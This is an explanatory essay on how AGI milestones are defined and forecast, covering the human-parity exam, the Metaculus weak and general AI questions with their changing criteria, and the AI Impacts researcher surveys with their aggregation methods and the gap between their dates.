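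The parity exam doesn't correspond to any one of these levels. Its students might be at the 90th percentile of everyone who has studied their subject, so a machine that passed could be Expert at technical questions without being Competent at most other mental work. A machine could also fail the exam despite being Competent at every kind of mental work, as good as the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation.

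*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a different baseline, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI in ten categories worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on decades of intelligence testing.

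| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A written science exam draws mainly on the first four abilities. GPT-5 earned 36 of those 40 points, twice as many as GPT-4, but only 21 of the other 60. A two-hour exam barely tests long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, which matters a great deal in a job. A machine could therefore pass the parity exam while falling well short of this definition. Judging by the table, interviewers who wanted to favour the students in 2025 would probably have tested visual processing, at which GPT-5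 was much weaker than at mathematics.

The total is harder to defend than the individual scores. The equal weights are a choice, and nothing shows that a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still be crippled by having no long-term memory. Borrowing the categories from human psychology is also a problem. Psychologists grouped these abilities by how test scores vary together among people, so a person's result on a few tests indicates how well they would do at related skills. Machines may not follow the same pattern. A model could do well on a sample of visual puzzles but fail one that almost any adult could solve.

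Human baselines can also go out of date. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human results came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The parity exam avoids this problem because new students take it alongside the machine. But the standard then depends on which students take part, so a machine could fail against a strong trio when it would have passed against a weaker one.

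### What results in science and mathematics imply

One trader on the Manifold market bought Yes shares, reasoning that language models were already close to expert level on at least some types of exam question. Strong evidence supports this. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on the hardest part of GPQA. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both companies have released stronger models since.

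None of these results counts as passing the exam. The question writers didn't design the problems to favour people over machines, and no panel of three students answered them under the exam's conditions. Olympiad problems in particular suit a system trained on large amounts of competition mathematics, and a physics student who has never trained for competitions might do badly at them. Beating such a student on these problems is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an unfamiliar diagram.

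Given these results, a leading system in late 2026 would very probably outscore at least two of the students if the interviewers set ordinary graduate-level problems across the three subjects, since each student would be outside their own field for most of the exam. The remaining doubt is how many questions the interviewers could find that the students can answer and the machine can't. They have only two hours, and they need enough of these questions to outweigh the rest of the exam.

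## Lists of tasks: the Metaculus questions on general AI

The parity exam relies on new questions written by interviewers, but its author also tried a definition built from existing tests. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, Anthony (2020) listed four tasks and asked when a single system would be able to do all of them. He explained in the earliest version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, that he wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. He thought the four tasks were a somewhat lower bar than the exam.

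A harder companion, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), opened seven months later.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win Loebner silver | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test once, with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust Winograd-type test | At least 90% on average across the subjects of the MMLU test |
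| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the exam pages | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS test |
| Game or physical task | Learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent |

A Winograd puzzle is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder, but if "long" becomes "short", "it" is the van. WinoGrande, an example given in the criteria, is a large collection of such puzzles. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. In 2016, a mathematics score of 600 out of 800 was at the 75th percentile. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from 1984 in which the player explores an underground pyramid.

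MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. APPS is a set of programming problems. Only the system's first program for each problem counts, and it must pass every test case.

Both questions also require a "unified" system, meaning one integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or to name the objects it sees while playing the game or building the car. Four specialist programs sharing one menu wouldn't qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot would qualify if it wrote a separate game-playing program and then ran it, as many AI agents now can.

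Either question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, so neither needs an outside examiner, as the parity exam does. If people dispute a claim about weakly general AI, Anthony and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For general AI, a vote by the question's author and two experts is enough by itself. Both questions resolve to the date when somebody first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, which could be well before anyone rules on it.

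The human baselines are odd. Anthony described his four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but one requires a 75th-percentile score on the SAT, which most students don't reach. The tasks on the general list are supposed to be achievable by at least some humans, which is doubtful for MMLU. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates that specialists would average about 90 percent if each answered only in their own field, and probably nobody could reach that average alone. Another task on the same list, building a model car, is much easier and could be done by a patient hobbyist.

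### How the wording changed

By March 2023, Metaculus had changed "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title of the easier question to "weakly general AI", as a copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows. The four tasks stayed the same, so a forecast that people had once quoted as a date for AGI was now presented as a date for the less impressive-sounding "weakly general AI".

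Both of those versions allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. The limit guarded against contamination, which occurs when training data include a test's questions or answers. A contaminated system can score well from memory, so its score is poor evidence of how it would do on new problems.

A February 2026 copy of the question no longer contains the limit. Metaculus does not appear to have explained the change, but the rule would have been very hard to apply. Developers train language models on huge numbers of web pages, which very probably include more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish the contents. A strict reading might have disqualified every leading model, however good it was at mathematics. Removing the limit solved this problem but also removed the protection against memorised answers.

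Metaculus also relaxed its general AI question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies an older version, requires at least 75 percent on every MMLU subject and an average of 90 percent. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps the average but has no minimum for each subject.

The old rule had a serious flaw, which may or may not be why Metaculus dropped it. In 2024, researchers led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh checked a sample of MMLU and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. A system with perfect knowledge of virology could have scored below 75 percent because of errors in the answer key.

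### Mollick's claim that only the Atari game remains

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, posted that AI had met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI, leaving only the game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Mollick was roughly right about what AI in general could do by then, but every step of his statement has a problem if we read it as a claim about the written criteria.

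GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games is strong evidence that it could pass a Loebner silver test, but only if the test uses the prize's shortest format. The Metaculus criterion also requires a system to pass reliably, and GPT-4.5 did much worse without its persona prompt.

GPT-3 fell just short of the required 90 percent on the Winograd test. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model reported a best score of 89.7 percent on the original puzzles and 77.7 percent on WinoGrande. The first score was also contaminated, since OpenAI found 132 of the original puzzles in the training data. GPT-4 scored only 87.5 percent on WinoGrande in 2023. Google's ST-MoE had reached about 96 percent the year before, but only after training on WinoGrande's own examples, and it couldn't have read an exam page because it handled only text. The best models of 2026 would probably score above 90 percent,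 but developers rarely report this test any more, so someone would have to run it again to check.

The SAT criterion is the least in doubt of the three. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 in mathematics, well above the 600 that the criterion gives as a guide. However, OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them, whereas the criterion requires the model to work only from images of the pages. Later models are much better at reading images, so few people would expect them to fail.

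The biggest problem is that Mollick's three results come from three different models, but the question requires a single model. GPT-5 is a better candidate than any of them because it passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test and can read images. Nobody appears to have published results for GPT-5 or any later model on all four tasks under the question's conditions.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Mollick was right that the game, Montezuma's Revenge, is the least settled item. Many game-playing programs learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earns points. In this game the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything, so a program that starts with random moves almost never gets any feedback. A DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games in 2015 scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

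Specialised programs later solved Montezuma's Revenge. NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps* describes Go-Explore, a family of programs from Uber's AI researchers that saves promising points in earlier games, returns to them and explores from there. Go-Explore beat the human world record on the game, but it couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam. It also needed billions of frames of play, while the criterion allows 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second.

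Recent general-purpose models approach games differently because they have read about them, can look at a screen and can plan in words. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that in September a hobbyist had the model play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The run took about 24 hours, about 22 of them pauses for the model to think, and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's standard prices.

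Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant to learning. This benchmark puts a system in small, unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions it needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed.

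These results make it likely that a leading model could explore all 24 rooms, but they don't meet the criterion. The Portal software gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots, and the Atari item allows only visual inputs. Whoever resolves the question would also have to decide whether the game may pause while the model thinks. The limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that only playing time counts. The jumps would be much harder for a model that had to react in real time.

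Contamination is a problem here too. The web is full of maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, so a language model's training data may include the location of every key. The rules limit how long the system may play but don't restrict its training data. A person could also read a walkthrough first, but a system that follows a memorized map has shown less ability to learn than one that explores.

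The forecasts don't suggest that people considered the game itself especially hard. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes. In November 2025, the median forecast among its 62 forecasters was April 29, 2026. The median for weakly general AI was about a year and a half later, even though its 100-hour limit is far looser. The two questions may not use the same standard of success, but the gap would make sense if forecasters were more worried about the other requirements, or about whether anyone would combine them all.

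### Evidence on the general list

AI systems have passed the knowledge item. OpenAI's o1 averaged about 92 percent on MMLU in 2024, and newer models do as well or better. MMLU is now saturated, meaning the leading systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them or measure further progress. Gema's team estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, so the difference between 92 and 95 percent may reflect agreement with a faulty answer key as much as knowledge.

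The coding item is probably within reach, but there is little public evidence. According to a Longterm Wiki summary of an article from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, systems of that generation were well short on both the coding and robotics items. Coding models have improved a lot since then, but their developers now mostly report results on newer tests. A high score on one of those doesn't show that a model would score 90 percent on APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every check.

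Nobody has run the two-hour conversation test. It adds images and audio to the demands of Barnett's adversarial test, so a system that writes convincingly could still fail because of its voice. However, a single pass is enough, even a lucky one, if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed. The Loebner-type test is easier, but a system has to pass it reliably.

Assembling the model car is the task furthest from being demonstrated. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes the closest evidence for a general-purpose model, which comes from Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tests' tasks alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one of them without human help in under ten minutes, failing only to move a ball into position. That failure is a bad sign for the car, because assembling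 a detailed model consists almost entirely of moving small objects into position.

The machine has to work from instructions written for people, and the same unified system must pass the other three tests, so a factory robot programmed to build this one kit wouldn't be enough either.

### Forecasts that moved later

The table gives the community medians from dated copies of the Metaculus pages, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets where a copy includes them.

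| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (2026–2038) |
| August 2025 | April 2027 (2026–2030) | July 2032 (2027–2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (2028–2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 (2026–2029) | November 2030 (2028–2036) |

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gives an even earlier Metaculus median for weakly general AI, October 18, 2025, as of when the market opened. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick pointed out in March 2026 that Metaculus forecasters now expected it later than they had before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

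The median in Metaculus' August 2025 copy was April 19, 2027. By late July 2026 it was August 23, 2028, 16 months later, although models had improved a great deal in between. Part of this shift comes from the passage of time. If a forecaster thinks the question has the same 3.5 percent chance of resolving every month, the median is always a little under 20 months away, so it moves back a month for every month that passes without resolution. Eleven months passed between the two copies, so this effect accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five came from forecasters becoming somewhat more pessimistic.

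A simple model helps to explain how that could happen while AI was improving. Let $T_i$ be the date when one unified system can do task $i$, having kept its ability at the others, and let $D$ be the delay before somebody demonstrates this or credibly claims it. The question resolves at about

$$\max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4) + D.$$

If the Atari game is the last item that AI masters, better conversation or mathematics doesn't bring the date forward. Faster progress on the game doesn't either if the expected delay before testing grows by as much. A forecaster who sees capable models appear month after month without anyone testing them on the list has good reason to expect a longer delay.

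One trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program for Atari games, came out. It says that only the requirement that a unified system learn the game was keeping the question open. These comments support the first two explanations, the unmet item and the "unified" clause, but they come from two people.

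The third explanation, that nobody is running the tests, is conjecture, but it fits the incentives. A company gains little from announcing that its model can explore a pyramid in a 1984 video game, and the Portal run suggests that money isn't the obstacle. The factors that users have listed on the Metaculus pages don't help us choose between these explanations. One is a joke about an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, and another is that a collapse in AI funding would make general AI arrive earlier.

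The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In autumn 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, almost 12 months earlier than in July, and the median for general AI was November 8, 2030, about 23 months earlier. Astra's release in September seems the most likely cause, though nothing on the page confirms it. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, which means the forecast gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by then. That date has passed without a resolution, but Metaculus could still decide that a system announced by then met the criteria.

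### The title and the fine print

People usually go by the questions' titles and quote the median as the date when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI. Critics object that the median is a forecast of when AI will meet the listed criteria, which are a conversation test, a pronoun test, a school exam and a video game. Others suspect that forecasters predict what the title describes and pay little attention to the list. If so, the median roughly indicates when they expect something they would call AGI, but it is a bad forecast of when the question will resolve.

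Other Metaculus forecasts somewhat support this suspicion. In autumn 2026, a question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence had a median of 28.1 months. Added to the weak AGI median of September 2027, that gives early 2030, about ten months before the median for general AI. Superintelligence would then arrive before a system that can chat for two hours and build a model car, as the general AI question requires. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, it looks as if many forecasters imagined something more capable than a system that passes the four weak items.

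The traders who bet because of the Atari game and the "unified" clause had clearly read the detailed resolution criteria. The community median probably mixes such forecasters, who should react to a new Atari result, with others who should react to a general impression that AI is getting smarter. The proportions are unknown, so the median's movements are hard to interpret.

The titles also mislead in the other direction, when companies talk about AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A credible statement from a developer can settle either Metaculus question if it addresses the listed criteria. Brockman's statement doesn't settle them because believing that Astra is AGI doesn't address criteria such as the model car or the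 24 rooms.

### Whether a list can show generality

The deeper objection, which would remain even if everyone read the criteria, is that a system might do four narrow tasks and be poor at most other things, including learning a job. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares bad definitions of this kind to measuring happiness by how often a person smiles in a day. Adopting that measure would leave someone with a worse understanding of happiness than keeping a vague idea of it. On this view, a different selection of tasks could make the same models look either nearly human or hopeless.

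The essay's main example was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which a series of GPT models scored 0.0 percent. But by autumn 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on that benchmark before 2027 to be 96.5 percent. The essay's argument doesn't depend on this example, and the rapid change arguably strengthens it, because a task that seems to require general intelligence when nobody can automate it may turn out to need much less.

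The same thing happened even faster with ARC-AGI-3. The best model scored about 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and six months later Astra nearly saturated it with the more favourable harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers nevertheless said saturating it was not proof of AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

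Even the harder list may be too easy. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 percent chance on the market's creator not being willing to use the term AGI for the first system that satisfies the list. This is a very rough indication, because the market had only seven traders and depends on one person's judgement.

Defenders of lists reply that no single task has to establish general intelligence. Programs have played single games or solved one kind of puzzle for decades, but a program built for Atari can't explain what a pronoun refers to. When one system does several very different things, the simplest explanation is some ability that the tasks share. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a broader argument of this kind in a 2026 *Nature* commentary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their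 conclusion that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Briefly's repost, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes their evidence, which ranges from writing code and poetry to GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test.

This is a good reason for the "unified" clause, because without that clause a collection of specialist systems could satisfy the weak question. It is less convincing when applied to a list of tasks that developers have been able to read since 2020. They could train a single model on each of the four tasks separately, and its success would then be evidence of four skills rather than a shared ability.

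New test questions would reduce this problem, as Metaculus (2026) argues for FutureEval, its benchmark of AI forecasting. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their predictions, so contamination is much harder, and the organisers can keep adding more difficult questions to avoid saturation. Question writers can't easily replace the tasks in a long-running milestone, because that would change what people had already forecast.

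The neglected Atari item may be the most informative one on the weak list. Developers have spent years improving their models at conversation and mathematics, but they have little commercial reason to train them on Montezuma's Revenge. A general-purpose model that explored all 24 rooms without special training or a memorized walkthrough would be better evidence of generality than another high SAT score.

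## Surveys of AI researchers: machines better and cheaper at every task

Any short list of tasks leaves out most of what people do. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by asking when machines will be able to do everything, or nearly everything, that people are paid to do. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed people who publish AI papers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098.

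### What the definitions require

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour occurs "when all occupations are fully automatable". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

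Unlike the Metaculus questions on general AI, neither definition requires a single system. A surgical robot, a translation program and a self-driving truck could all count towards HLMI even if they had nothing in common. In every other way, HLMI is much more demanding than the Metaculus questions. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it a very high bar because it covers every task, physical as well as intellectual.

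Both definitions include cost. A robot that performs surgery better than any surgeon but costs twice as much doesn't count, so the date when either milestone is reached depends on the price of chips, electricity and motors as well as on what AI can do.

Neither definition requires adoption. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, and full automation needs only machines that "could be built". Hospitals might still employ surgeons for decades after that point. AI Impacts also tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

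Respondents also have to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their forecasts are conditional. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042 on that assumption, but also see a 20 percent chance that a major war will stop progress before then. Their overall forecast for HLMI by 2042 would then be 40 percent.

Other surveys have used similar names for easier milestones. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, regardless of cost. Their median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked in 2019 about "human-level" machine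 intelligence, defined as machines collectively able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2060.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that leaving out the hardest tasks made the forecast date much earlier. The median forecast gave an even chance of automating 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99 percent within 50 years.

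Yet the date for 90 percent of tasks in the 2019 survey was slightly later than the date for every task in the 2016 survey, which Zhang and colleagues recalculated as 2058 using their own method. Respondents may have paid little attention to the definition, much as some Metaculus forecasters seem to answer a question's title rather than its detailed terms. Or researchers may have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, which would have offset the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked 2016 participants the original "every task" question again. Among the 49 people they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so small a sample the change was not statistically significant.

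### From answers to a date

In 2016 AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published the previous year at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people it contacted, 352 (about 21 percent) replied. For the latest survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

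Each respondent then gets one of two forms of the question, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say in how many years the chance that the milestone is feasible will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two forms produce different forecasts, though they should agree. In 2016 the median respondent to the first form gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent to the second gave it a 30 percent chance over the same period. If the chance is the same every year, 30 percent within 40 years implies an even chance within about 78 years. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, with timelines 57 percent shorter under the first form. They and AI Impacts use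 both forms and combine the answers. Müller and Bostrom used only the first form, which produces earlier dates, so their estimate of 2040 to 2050 isn't directly comparable with those of the later surveys.

Three answers per person don't make a full forecast, so the analysts fit a curve through them. They normally use a gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it starts at zero and can have a long tail. It has two parameters, a shape and a scale. With a shape of 2 and a scale of $\theta$ years, the chance that the milestone arrives within $t$ years is

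$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{\theta}\right)e^{-t/\theta}.$$

A computer picks the parameters that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points.

The last step is to combine the curves. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year and finds the year when the average reaches 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues instead draw one curve using the median shape and the median scale. Suppose there are only three respondents, whose answers fit the formula above with scales of 12, 24 and 48 years.

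| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 6 | 20 | 47 |
| Second respondent | 13 | 40 | 93 |
| Third respondent | 26 | 81 | 187 |
| Average of the probabilities | 10 | 39 | 125 |
| Median of the parameters | 13 | 40 | 93 |

After 40 years the respondents' chances are about 85, 50 and 20 percent. The average is just under 52 percent, so it crossed 50 percent a little earlier, after 39 years. The two methods give nearly the same middle date but differ by 32 years in the last column. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their real data, where the choice of method barely moved the 50 percent date but changed how steep the combined curve was.

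Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgement calls. The gamma curve always reaches 100 percent eventually, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who thinks there is a 15 percent chance that machines will never do every task. It counts that 15 percent as a late date instead. The published 90 percent dates are therefore much less trustworthy than the 50 percent ones.

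### Four surveys, two dates each

The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Responses | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059. Differences of a year or two like this usually come from rounding or reanalysis. The responses column counts everyone who took the survey, but each milestone question went to only some of them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI and 774 answered the one on full automation.

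The forecast HLMI date hardly changed in the six years between the first two surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the second and the third. The release of ChatGPT during those 14 months is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two venues to six in 2023, so the last two surveys drew on somewhat different groups of researchers.

The sample matters because forecasts differ between groups of researchers. In the 2019 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49 percent shorter than those who took it in North America. A survey with a larger share of Asian-educated researchers would report an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

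Müller and Bostrom's sample was the most unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of their 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a small field whose members are trying to build what the survey was about. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences.

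Writing to every author at the main conferences avoids this problem, but not everyone replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Zhang and colleagues compared people who replied with people who didn't and saw no sign of serious bias, though those who replied were cited somewhat less and more often worked at universities. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people have underrated the surveys because they misunderstand the method.

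A bigger problem for the latest survey is its coverage of the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey, and AI Impacts researchers think company staff are probably underrepresented. If those staff expect faster progress, as their public statements suggest, including more of them would move the forecast earlier than 2042. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect developments in 2025 or 2026.

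### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

In every survey, respondents have put full automation at least 56 years later than HLMI. This gap between the two columns is strange, because full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. An occupation is a collection of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. Full automation might even be feasible earlier, since its definition only requires that the machines could be built.

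AI Impacts put each question to a different group of researchers. The gap therefore shows that similar groups give very different dates depending on the question, not that individual researchers contradict themselves.

The gap between the two forecasts looks large partly because it is measured in years. In 2016 the combined forecast gave full automation a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Between those points, a difference of ten percentage points shifts the date by about 25 years. But the gap is also large in probability. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 45 years, while linear interpolation between the two published points gives full automation only about a 20 percent chance by then.

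The order of the questions may be one cause of the gap. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine doing the work of a priest or a kindergarten teacher is likely to give a late date for "all occupations". People asked about HLMI didn't have to think of a hard case first. If this is the main cause, 2098 is a more considered answer than 2042. Asking the HLMI question after the same occupation questions would test this.

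The word "occupation" could also make respondents think about obstacles to adoption, such as unions, licences and customers who prefer a human, even when told to ignore them. In that case 2098 is partly a forecast of when jobs will disappear, and the HLMI date is the better guide to what machines will be able to do.

Researchers may also take "task" to mean something short and self-contained, like an item in an AI benchmark, but think of an occupation as involving years of responsibility, dealing with colleagues and learning on the job. If so, both dates could be sincere forecasts of different events. The HLMI date would be for machines that can do any well-defined piece of work, which is much less than the definition requires.

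Many respondents may have had no settled view, and of the explanations for the gap, this one casts the most doubt on both dates. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He thinks that people without a firm opinion make one up on the spot, and that the wording sways their answer. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and might never have thought about the question in these terms.

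The 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, and for 15 of them the median answer was exactly ten years. In 2022, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years. Respondents would hardly have given the same round number so often if they had worked out separate estimates for tasks as different as folding laundry, writing pop songs and discovering the laws of physics in a virtual world. The forecast date for full automation has also been unstable, moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023.

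Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that the different definitions and ways of asking contribute to it. AI Impacts said that the two questions had "as always" got very different answers in the 2023 survey. News reports nevertheless tend to give the HLMI date alone as the year when experts expect human-level AI. Anyone who uses 2042 in this way should have a reason to prefer the answer about tasks to the one about occupations, and the surveys don't provide one.

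The changes over time are somewhat more reliable, because the wording has stayed nearly the same and any bias it causes should affect every survey. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years earlier and the full-automation date 66 years earlier. Researchers came to expect faster progress, though neither column shows when they expect it to end.

### How the 2016 milestones fared

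Nobody can score a forecast for 2061 yet, but the forecast dates for some of the 32 narrower milestones had arrived by early 2023. For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. AI Impacts defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve the milestone in less than a year if the laboratory chose to.

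Alexander compared the median forecasts with what had happened, with help from other judges on the unclear cases. By his count, AI had reached 11 of the milestones. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, so they showed no overall bias. They had given AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, the year he judged that it happened. Their one bad miss was being 90 percent sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then.

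A separate tally from February 2023 counted ten milestones as met, leaving out only the history essay, while the forecasts implied about nine. It also reported a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to arrive one and a half times as fast. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so their forecasts were only slightly better than uninformed guesses.

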